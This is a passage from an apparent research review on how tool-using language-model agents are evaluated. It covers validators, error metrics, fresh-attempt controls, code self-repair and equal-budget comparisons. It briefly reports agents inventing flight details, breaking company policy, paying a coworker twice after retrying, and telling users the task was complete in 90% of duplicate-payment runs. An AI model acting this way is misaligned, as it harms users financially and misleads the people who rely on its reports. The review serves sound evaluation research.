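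A follow-up experiment removed one source of noise by giving every arm the same initial plan for each task. GPT-5.4 did the planning and execution, and the researchers varied the validator. With GPT-5.4 as validator and up to five plans allowed, the executability rate rose by 0.006 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.030), a net gain of one task in 164. Final success did not change. The validated arm used 40,700 more tokens per task and took almost three minutes longer.

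In one arm of the follow-up, the system told the executor that its plan had been accepted, although nothing had checked it. Final success dropped by 7.3 points, with an interval from −14.0 to −1.2. Being told that a plan was accepted can apparently change the executor's behaviour. This complicates the main comparison too, because validated and unvalidated arms differ in what the executor reads as well as in what the validator catches.

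The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of extra computation. Dual-Loop can write and revise several plans before it acts, and only a comparison using the same amount of computation would show whether an agent without a validator would do as well. Each arm attempted each task once, so the intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between repeated attempts at the same task. The study had no arm that used constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing arguments in the wrong format. Such an arm would show how many of the invalid calls a simple format constraint could have prevented.

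### What each metric misses

The choice of error metric matters well beyond this study. Suppose an agent has to pay a coworker €50, and the reference solution is to look up the coworker's account and then pay. The table shows the scores of four possible runs. The final-state check tests only whether the coworker has received a payment of €50.

| Run | Matches reference exactly | Calls that match | First invalid call | Final-state check | Money paid in error |
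|---|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Looks up the account, pays €50 | Yes | 2 of 2 | None | Pass | €0 |
| Tries to pay a wrong ID and the tool rejects it, looks up the account, pays €50 | No | 2 of 3 | Call 1 | Pass | €0 |
| Looks up the account, pays €50, sees a timeout and pays again | No | 2 of 3 | None | Pass | €50 |
| Looks up the account, pays €500 | No | 1 of 2 | None | Fail | €450 |

**Exact match with a reference sequence** is easy to compute and compare, and it suits tasks that have only one correct path. On other tasks it undercounts success. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) notes that an agent may use an equivalent tool or a different valid order. Exact match is especially misleading when an agent recovers from an error, because the extra steps break the match even if the agent completes the task.

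Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, had models work through chains of tools in which each tool returned a number that determined the next call. At a depth of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B made 57% of its calls correctly when it was given a correct history, and 18% when it had to continue from its own. The tools computed their outputs with hidden constants, so a model that made one wrong call could not get back to the reference values. Across the models, none of the 869 calls that followed an error matched the reference. A model that always continued sensibly after an error would also have scored zero, so the gap doesn't show that early mistakes made the models' later decisions worse.

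Noorain and colleagues then rescored the stored answers by checking whether each call was right given the value the model had at that point. On this measure, an earlier error reduced the accuracy of later calls by about 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for another small model. Under exact matching, the loss had been 100% for both. The intervals are wide, and copying a number from the previous turn is an easy test. The new score also has a weakness, since a model can make every later call correctly from a wrong value and still deliver a wrong result.

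Scoring plans against a reference can also change which model looks best at planning. In *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026) used language models as judges to score plans from 14 models in two ways. The first method compared each plan's steps with those of a reference plan. On this measure, o3-mini came first, with about 50% of its plans in the top two grades, compared with at most 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second method scored seven separate qualities, such as whether each step used a suitable tool, and Claude came first with 84.8 points out of 100.

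**The share of correct steps** gives partial credit and can show where an agent needs work. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) separates recall, the share of reference calls that the agent made, from precision, the share of the agent's relevant calls that match the reference. In the table above, the repaired run and the double payment both have full recall and a precision of two-thirds, although only the double payment cost money. The average also doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in a few tasks, which lets more tasks succeed, or spread over many.

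**First-error depth** helps a developer find where sequences break, and it accepts any valid sequence of calls. It doesn't measure anything after the first error, so it can't distinguish an agent that fixes its mistake in the next call from one that never does. In a test with unreliable tools, *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) classified what agents did in failed runs. The agent kept making calls after the first tool error without recovering in 48.6% of these runs and gave up early in 26.7%, and these two behaviours need different fixes.

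Raw depth also depends on the length of the run. A run of two calls, both valid, has a depth of 3, while a run of ten calls whose first invalid call is the sixth has a depth of 6. A valid call can also have the wrong value, such as a payment of €500 instead of €50, without changing the executability rate. Similarly, PlanCompiler's seven checks passed a filter with the wrong salary.

Checking **the final state** comes closest to measuring whether the user got what they asked for, but it misses errors in anything the check doesn't examine. *ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor and colleagues, 2025) uses a short evaluation program for each task of a simulated office assistant. The program tests whether the goal was met and whether anything else changed that should not have. It can also accept several outcomes, which a comparison with a single expected copy of the database can't. For example, if a user asks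 when Bob is free "next Friday", two different dates can be right.

Even a thorough check of the end state reveals little about how the agent got there. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined successful customer-service runs by three models on τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Rezaeian and colleagues used. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or inventing a flight detail. On retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 had a higher success rate than Kimi K2 Thinking (0.68 against 0.61), but excluding successes with violations lowered its rate to 0.16 and Kimi's to 0.27. A language model identified the violations, and a manual review of the 131 flagged airline runs confirmed about 94% of them. The exclusion rule is strict, since a single misstated policy disqualifies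 a run just as an unauthorized refund does.

**Cost-weighted error** addresses that last problem by giving serious errors more weight. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give minor violations a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and severe ones 1. They define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of the runs that contain one. The weights are a judgment and can affect the score more than the data do. Under this scheme, 100 runs score 0.10 whether 40 of them contain a minor violation or 10 contain a severe one. Few companies would consider those results equally bad if the minor violations were formatting slips and the severe ones were deleted databases.

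Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. Reporting the number of severe errors alongside the weighted score avoids the same problem. A study also has to decide whether damage still counts after the agent repairs it. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) gives reversible damage half the weight of irreversible damage, and still counts it at that weight if the agent recovers.

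### When clean execution matters more than final success

If a tool rejects a bad call and nothing changes, the mistake only adds one call and a few seconds. For contact lookups or read-only queries, final success is a better measure than the first invalid step, and a validator like the one used on BFCL would help the user little.

Clean execution matters more when the agent can't undo the calls it made before an error. An agent might book a nonrefundable flight and then discover that the hotel tool needs a membership number the user never gave. The agent may still finish the job if the user supplies the number, but otherwise the money spent on the flight is lost. A validator that checked for missing information before the first call could have caught the problem before any money was spent. Rezaeian and colleagues also argue that clean execution matters more in tasks that use scarce resources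 or require a person to step in after each failure.

The executability rate is still a poor measure of harm, because the most harmful mistakes often consist of valid calls. In a test from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026), a payment tool returned an error that didn't show whether the payment had gone through. Two runs met all eleven task requirements, but in one the agent had retried without checking and paid a coworker twice.

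*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured such duplicates directly in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email and other work. A run counts as a task success if the end state is right, and as an exactly-once success if, in addition, no action took effect more often than required. A run in which the agent charges a customer twice and later refunds the extra charge can pass the first test but fails the second. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report would not have alerted anyone.

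Li also tested a validator that checked whether a timed-out request had taken effect before letting the agent repeat it. When the request had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the validator cut duplicates from 9% of runs to none. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing and the validator allowed the retry. Duplicates then occurred in 68% of runs with the validator and 61% without it.

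No lookup can solve the second case unless the service guarantees a maximum delay. Li proves that a lost request and a late one look identical until the late one arrives, so an agent that always retries lost requests will sometimes duplicate late ones. If the service accepts an idempotency key with every request, an identifier that lets it recognize and ignore repeats, duplicates from late requests fall from 61% to 9% without a validator. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key or changed it when they retried.

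*RetryBench* (2026) points out that scoring retries only by duplicates rewards an agent that leaves every uncertain payment unresolved, while scoring them only by final state rewards one that retries blindly and gets lucky. It instead records the agent's choice once and replays it in every hidden situation consistent with what the agent could see, so a retry that works only because the first request happened to fail doesn't count as a sound decision. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) finds that checking before a retry reduced duplicates while task success stayed high.

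The metric also affects which actions a developer would check. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated runs of 20 actions and gave different checking policies the same amount of computation. A policy that checked the actions most likely to fail completed 48.8% of tasks, and 14.75% of its runs included a seriously harmful error. A policy that also considered how much damage an error would do, and whether anyone could reverse it, completed 47.0% of tasks and cut harmful runs to 7.02%. A developer who measured only task success would choose the first policy, even though it had about twice as many harmful runs. Zhang and colleagues assumed how many errors each kind of check removes, so their result supports checking actions whose errors would be damaging or hard to reverse, but doesn't show how well a real validator would catch those errors.

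## Planning puzzles and code repair: the check or the extra attempt

The main tool-call comparison had no resampling control, so part of any gain credited to its validator could have come from the extra plans. Such a control gets as many attempts or tokens as the validated pipeline but starts each attempt from scratch. If the validator will be available in actual use, it should filter the control's attempts too, because a developer could build that simpler system just as easily.

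Researchers have compared feedback loops with this control on planning puzzles and code repair since 2023. In most of these experiments, much or all of the loop's advantage over one-shot generation disappears.

### What extra attempts achieve on their own

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

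1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Five fresh attempts with a reliable check would therefore beat a pipeline that made five attempts and solved 75% of such tasks, even though that pipeline would do far better than one-shot generation at 30%.

The formula holds for a single task or for tasks of equal difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the rest. The average p is still 0.3, but five attempts solve only 49.5% of the tasks. Experimenters can't calculate the control's score from the one-shot success rate, so they have to run the control.

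The formula also counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, even if the system returns a different attempt. Suppose again that p is 0.3, and that a validator accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The system makes up to five attempts and returns the first answer that the validator accepts. It returns a correct answer for 61% of tasks, a wrong one for 32% and nothing for 7%. More attempts could raise the 61% to no more than 66%, because only 66% of accepted answers are correct.

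### Selecting, stopping and informing

A validator can select among attempts, decide when to stop, and inform the next attempt. Measuring each contribution takes a different pair of arms:

| Contribution | Arm that has it | Arm that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting among attempts | Fresh attempts, and the validator picks one | The same attempts, with a majority vote or a random pick |
| Deciding when to stop | A revision loop that ends when the validator accepts | The same loop with a fixed number of rounds |
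| Informing the next attempt | Retries with feedback | Fresh retries, with the same validator selecting and stopping |

If each attempt starts fresh and the check never errs, stopping once an answer passes saves tokens but doesn't change which tasks the system solves. In a revision loop, stopping also keeps the model from spoiling a correct answer.

Feedback usually includes both the model's failed attempt and a diagnosis. In a placebo arm, the model sees its failed attempt and is told only that it was wrong. Comparing this arm with fresh retries shows the effect of seeing the old attempt, and comparing it with full feedback shows the effect of the diagnosis.

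### GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on four puzzles, with 100 instances of each. In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it has to give connected points different colours. In Blocksworld, it has to plan moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised.

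Ordinary software can check any proposed solution to these puzzles without error. The feedback loops ran for up to 15 rounds, with either this software or GPT-4 itself as the validator. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Arm | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Loop, GPT-4 checks its own work | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
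| Loop, software says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Loop, software names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh attempts, majority vote | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| 15 fresh attempts, software check | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh attempts, software check | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Selection accounts for much of the gain. With 15 fresh attempts, replacing a majority vote with the software check raised the Blocksworld score from 42% to 68% and the graph colouring score from 14% to 40%. The formula can greatly overestimate the score when tasks differ in difficulty. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance on every Blocksworld puzzle, 15 attempts would solve more than 99.9% of them, not 68%.

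GPT-4 was poor at checking its own work, mainly because of false alarms. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It caught 99.5% of the wrong Mystery plans, so the catch rate alone would make it look almost perfect. On Blocksworld, where its false alarm rate was 15%, self-checking did help.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters much less than earlier work had claimed. Three of the puzzle types support this, but Blocksworld doesn't. The model solved 87% of the Blocksworld puzzles when the feedback named the first error, compared with 60% when it was told only that its answer was wrong and 68% with 15 fresh attempts. These gaps are unlikely to be chance. Even with 25 fresh attempts, the model solved only 72%.

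Blocksworld feedback may be unusually useful because it identifies the first impossible move, and the plan up to that point is at least executable. In graph colouring, by contrast, changing one point's colour can create a conflict elsewhere. But the same kind of feedback did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, so the model probably also has to understand the terms used to describe the error.

### An answer key inside the loop

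Some early reports of successful self-correction depended on information that no real system would have. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated such experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In the original design, the program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as they matched. Huang and colleagues then ran the loop without the key:

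| Model and questions | First answer | Loop stopped by answer key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key leaked information into the loop because it determined when the loop stopped, even though the model never saw it. It acted as a validator with a 100% catch rate and no false alarms, so revision could fix wrong answers but couldn't spoil correct ones. The leak is worse on the common-sense questions because they are multiple choice. As Stechly and colleagues point out, a system can solve any question with n options without reasoning, by trying a different option after each rejection.

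GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 70B also lost accuracy without the key. Llama 2's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. All four models date from 2023, and current systems may not share their weakness as judges. But the flaw in the experimental design doesn't depend on the model.

In a task that asks for text meeting a list of requirements, Huang and colleagues also found that the original feedback prompt contained clearer instructions than the first prompt. With these prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 using seven model calls. When they put clear instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. A fair control therefore needs the same task instructions as the self-correction loop, as well as the same number of attempts.

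A loop can also decide when to stop without an answer key or a validator. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) detects when revising no longer changes an answer and spends the remaining computation on a fresh attempt. At equal computation, it matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks. So even with a better stopping rule, revision was not generally more accurate than drawing more answers.

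### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Feedback is most likely to help with code, because running a program can produce a specific error message. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairs with fresh programs from Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each repair, the model received the failed program and the error message, explained the fault and wrote a new version. Every first draft and every repair counted towards the budget.

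For a similar budget, repairs worked better when the model had several different drafts to start from. On competition-style problems, GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each one once, which gave a success rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, the success rate was only 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Counting tokens instead of programs gave the same overall trends.

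The quality of the diagnosis limited what repair could achieve. Sixteen programmers wrote feedback on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. With their feedback, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own. In a manual review, 32 of 80 GPT-4 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 human ones. Poor feedback can also make the output worse. When *GNNVerifier* (2026) replaced its validator for tool plans with a simpler one that scored steps largely in isolation, the corrected plans were worse in several settings than plans made with no validator.

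Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effects of the diagnosis and the old attempt with a placebo arm. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small open-weight models, attempted 378 short Python tasks. If the first program failed, the model had up to eight retries. All arms started from the same first programs and stopped when a program passed the tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

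| Arm | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh retries | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and "wrong" | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output and written diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Test feedback raised the smallest model's score 12.2 points above one-shot generation but left it 6.1 points below fresh retries. Without the fresh-retry control, researchers would have credited the feedback with a benefit that came entirely from trying again.

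The placebo arm suggests why. Adding test output to the bare statement that the program was wrong raised scores by 0 to 2.6 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Seeing the failed program lowered the two smaller models' scores by 6 to 7 points. They tended to copy it, which Verma calls anchoring. Of the retries that showed the old program, 33% to 68% produced a near-identical one, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries.

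Verma also tested two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder, and found the same pattern. The better a model's first attempts were, the less seeing them hurt its results. At 7B parameters, the loss was only about two points. The written diagnosis did slightly better than fresh retries at that size, but the difference could be due to chance, and the diagnosis used two and a half times as many tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's strongest models, whose first drafts are much better.

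Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested larger models on 164 programming problems. Each model could either make up to four repairs or draw five fresh programs:

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with fresh programs | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
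| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

The smallest model again did better with fresh programs, while the larger ones did as well or better with repair. The differences are six problems or fewer, so chance could explain them. The two methods also used different temperatures, zero for repair and 0.8 for fresh programs.

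Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than fresh sampling, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of stopping early. Repair stopped once a program passed, whereas fresh sampling apparently drew all five programs even if the first was correct. For Llama 3.3 70B, each fresh program used about 280 tokens. The model solved 136 of the 164 problems on its first attempt in the repair arm. If fresh sampling had succeeded as often on the first attempt and stopped after each success, it would have needed at most 276 programs, or about 78,000 tokens, compared with the 112,000 that repair used. By the same estimate, fresh sampling would also have used fewer tokens than repair for the other three models.

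Error messages also differ in how much they reveal about a fault. An undefined-name message identifies the fault, while a failed test often shows only that there is one. Across all seven models in Arimbur's main experiment, repair fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors and about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave the wrong output.

In all three code studies, the tests that guided the loop also decided whether a program counted as correct, so whenever any attempt was correct, the system returned a correct program. This can make both repair and fresh programs look better than they would in practice, where developers rarely have a complete set of tests, but it doesn't favour repair when both arms use the tests in the same way. Verma's feedback also quoted inputs and expected outputs from the scoring tests, which could only have helped the feedback arm, yet that arm did no better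 than fresh retries. An evaluation can avoid the problem by scoring programs with tests that the loop never uses.

### Blocksworld under one time limit

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated fresh attempts against move-by-move feedback on 102 Blocksworld puzzles, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Each arm had 180 seconds per puzzle. In the direct arm, the model wrote a complete plan and software checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model started again without being told why it had failed. In the step-by-step arm, the model made one move at a time in a simulator, saw the new arrangement of blocks after each move, and could reset at any time.

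| | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Puzzles solved | 65 (63.7%) | 68 (66.7%) |
| Ran out of time | 37 | 28 |
| Gave up early | 0 | 6 |
| Average tokens per puzzle | 28,488 | 169,864 |

The direct arm is a resampling control with an error-free check, although the paper sometimes describes it as single-shot generation. The median number of attempts on the puzzles it solved was two, so at most 32 of its 65 successes came on the first attempt, and one-shot generation would have solved at most 31% of the puzzles. Step-by-step simulation beats that by at least 35 percentage points, but beats repeated attempts by only three.

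Even the three-point lead could easily be chance, because Göbel and colleagues ran each arm once per puzzle and the direct arm solved at least four puzzles that the step-by-step arm missed. The step-by-step model stopped working on those puzzles after wrongly classifying them as unsolvable. These misses reflect a poor stopping decision rather than poor feedback, and a rule that kept the model working until the time limit might have widened its lead.

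Both arms had the same amount of time, but the step-by-step arm used about six times as many tokens. The direct arm could have made many more attempts with that many tokens, for example by running them in parallel. It had already made a median of 15 attempts on the puzzles it failed, so it's unclear how many more puzzles it would have solved.

Göbel and colleagues suggest that the simulator helped so little because it showed whether each move was legal but not whether the move brought the model closer to the goal. They propose adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, which would test this explanation. A conventional planning program solved 87 of the 102 puzzles without a language model.

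### Correcting errors before the task begins

Information from a validator can also help without a retry. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had a model solve training problems while a simulator found the first invalid step in each plan. They added the correct behaviour for that step to the prompt as a short example. On new problems, the model made a single attempt with no validator, so selection and stopping could not have contributed to the gain.

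Corrections from 60 training problems raised DeepSeek V3's success rate from 33% to 89% on a small two-room grid and from 48% to 66% on Blocksworld. In another arm, the model planned move by move, and feedback from a validator that checked each proposed move raised success much less, from 41% to 45% on the grid and from 45% to 51% on Blocksworld. The two methods started from different prompts, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

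In a maze test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Kumar and Cohen also controlled for the extra examples by replacing the corrections with correct examples from randomly chosen steps. When the prompt included a drawing of the maze, success was 57% with the corrections and 51% with the random examples. Without the drawing, the rates were 30% and 8%. Targeting the model's errors therefore mattered most when the model had little other information about the maze. Randomly altering half of the corrections reduced success with the drawing from 55% to 35%.

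### Reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models without long reasoning, or with it switched off. Reasoning models may make better use of feedback, or may already have corrected the errors a validator would catch. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired OpenAI's early o1 reasoning models with error-free validators on harder puzzles, including Blocksworld problems that need at least 20 moves. However, such a loop has to be compared with fresh attempts to show what the feedback adds.

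*interwhen* (2026) measures the effect of the information in a validator's message more directly. It replayed saved reasoning from Qwen3-30B-Thinking on four-option questions, with and without the message, and measured the model's probability of choosing the correct option next. The message raised this probability by an average of 32.6 percentage points on maze questions and 7.9 points on questions about maps. Both versions contained the same earlier reasoning, so an extra attempt can't explain the difference. But the model had to answer immediately, and it might have found the error without the message if it had continued reasoning. The test also had no placebo message, so some of the effect could come from just learning that something was wrong.

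In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, tried over several rounds to rediscover 20 algorithms that the researchers had made it unlearn. It succeeded 20.5% of the time without a validator's feedback, 30.1% with its own feedback and 36.6% with feedback from a stronger model. In all three conditions, it rediscovered half of the 20 algorithms at least once. Feedback seems to have helped the model succeed more often on algorithms it could already recover, without helping it recover others. Extra fresh attempts would also help most on tasks the model can sometimes solve, so they might have produced some of the same gain.

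## Equal budgets and stronger models: what happens to the gain

A resampling control uses a pipeline's extra computation for fresh attempts, but a single model could also use it for one longer line of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested this alternative against five multi-agent designs, in which several calls to the same model divide the work and pass messages to one another. Every design had the same cap on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The questions were multi-hop, meaning the model has to chain several facts to answer them.

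The sequential design has a planner and an executor but no validator. The planner splits the question into ordered steps, each step gets an equal share of the budget and receives the earlier outputs, and a final call writes the answer. Some of the other designs include a form of checking. In the debate, two copies of the model answer the question and criticise each other, and a judge picks an answer. In the ensemble, a judge picks from several independent answers. The parallel design includes a skeptic role that looks for pitfalls.

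These are the average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue:

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
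| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the highest average at every budget except the smallest, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the sequential pipeline answered 72 MuSiQue questions that the single agent missed, but missed 124 that the single agent answered. In 23 of those 124, the right answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final output.

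Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, is an exception. On MuSiQue it beat the single agent at every budget, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Much of that lead may come from the prompt, because asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

### Why one agent should do at least as well

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents pass on. The agents compute M from C, so M can't hold more information about Y than C does:

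I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The rule is called the data processing inequality. The lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M, because a predictor that has C could always write the message and then do whatever the receiving agent would have done.

The guarantee assumes perfect use of context, but real models overlook things, especially in long or noisy texts. To simulate this, Tran and Kiela corrupted Qwen3's reasoning before it wrote its answer. With 30% of the tokens replaced at random, the single agent still scored higher than the sequential pipeline (24.3% vs. 21.7%). With 70% replaced, it scored lower (20.0% vs. 22.5%). The pipeline may have held up better because the corruption affected only the reasoning, not the outputs passed between steps.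 Inserting up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not put the pipeline ahead.

The argument also assumes that no stage adds new information. A validator that runs a program or looks up a record brings in facts that were not in C, so the inequality doesn't rule out a gain from such a check. The inequality does apply to planners and to judges that only reread the model's output.

### When equal caps are not equal budgets

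The budget setting for Gemini models is a guide rather than a hard limit. Under the 100-token cap, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 84 thinking tokens per question as a single agent and about 300 in the sequential design. This model alone accounts for more than 60% of the sequential design's average lead at that budget, so much of that lead is due to the cap not being enforced.

The reported thinking-token counts are also hard to interpret. With a 10,000-token budget, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent was 1,687 tokens per MuSiQue question, but the returned reasoning text came to only about 359. Tran and Kiela consider the count inflated, but the returned text could be a shortened version of the actual reasoning, in which case the count might be right.

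Even when a token cap works, systems under the same cap can use very different numbers of tokens. On FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 10,000-token cap, the ensemble scored slightly higher than the single agent (71.9% versus 69.2%), but its reported use was 4,543 thinking tokens per question, compared with 1,210 for the single agent. Under the 2,000-token cap, the ensemble's reported use fell to 1,426 tokens, roughly what the single agent used under the larger cap, and its score fell to 55.8%, 13 points below the single agent's 69.2%.

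### Calls, tokens, money and time

Researchers can equalize the number of model calls, the tokens, the cost or the running time, and the choice can decide which system performs better. Suppose a pipeline makes four calls, to plan, execute, check and revise, and solves 85% of its tasks. Each call reads the 1,000-token request and everything the earlier calls wrote, then writes 1,000 tokens. In total, the pipeline reads 10,000 tokens and writes 4,000.

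A fresh attempt reads 1,000 tokens, writes 1,000 and succeeds 35% of the time. If all tasks are equally hard and a free, error-free test picks out any correct attempt, the control does as follows:

| Budget held equal | Fresh attempts | Tasks solved by the control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model calls | 4 | 82% |
| Money, if writing a token costs five times as much as reading one | 5 | 88% |
| Tokens read and written | 7 | 95% |

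The pipeline does better than the control when both make the same number of calls, but worse at equal cost or equal tokens. A time limit could favour the control even more, because fresh attempts can run in parallel while the pipeline's calls must run in sequence.

*PACE* (2026), which pools comparisons of single-agent and multi-agent systems, reports mixed results. With the number of iterations held equal, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average on software and terminal tasks, over 18 comparisons of only 20 tasks each. At comparable computation, debate beat a majority vote over one model's answers by 1.3 points, and a mixture of agents beat it by 2.7 points.

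### A planner for business software

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) measure efficiency mainly by monetary cost. They point out that tool-call counts ignore the cost of reasoning and that running time depends on the servers. They tested agents on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development, and ERPNext for accounts, stock and orders.

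The single agent works in a terminal, writing commands that call the platform's API. In the multi-stage setup, a planner explores the system and writes a plan, and an executor carries it out. The planner and executor use the same model and tools as the single agent. There is no separate validator, so the comparison measures what the planning stage adds. A program scores each task by checking the state of the platform or, for lookups, the agent's answer.

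| Model and platform | Success, single | Success, with planner | Cost per task, single | Cost per task, with planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6, ServiceNow | 73.6% | 71.5% | $0.78 | $1.13 |
| Sonnet 4.6, GitLab | 76.5% | 80.8% | $0.28 | $0.36 |
| Sonnet 4.6, ERPNext | 67.6% | 74.4% | $0.46 | $0.68 |
| Sonnet 4.6, all tasks | 72.7% | 74.8% | $0.56 | $0.80 |
| Opus 4.6, ServiceNow | 79.1% | 79.7% | $1.94 | $1.68 |
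| Opus 4.6, GitLab | 80.2% | 76.1% | $0.50 | $0.63 |
| Opus 4.6, ERPNext | 76.8% | 79.7% | $0.72 | $1.72 |
| Opus 4.6, all tasks | 78.7% | 78.8% | $1.22 | $1.41 |

With Sonnet, the weaker model, the planner raised the overall success rate by 2.1 points and the cost by 43%. With Opus, it raised the success rate by 0.1 points and the cost by about 16%. Bechard and colleagues conclude that explicit planning mostly makes up for a model's weakness at complex tasks, and that a stronger model does this planning by itself. The results fit that explanation but are weak evidence for it. Each overall success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the difference between the two gains.

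The same caution applies to GitLab, where the planner lowered Opus's success rate by 4.1 points, or about eight of 192 tasks. The standard error is about 2.9 points for each arm. Bechard and colleagues suggest that planning gets in the way when a task is simple enough to do directly. But Sonnet gained 4.3 points on the same tasks, which is hard to explain that way unless the tasks are simple only for Opus.

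The planner's best result was with Sonnet on ERPNext. The planner arm solved 24 tasks that the single agent had failed, including 13 from templates labelled hard, which chain several dependent steps. The net gain was only 14 tasks, so the planner arm must also have failed about ten that the single agent had solved. The planner helped by looking up how the system defines its fields before anything depended on them. Some ERPNext fields have misleading names. For example, setting `so_required` to 1 allows invoices without a sales order.

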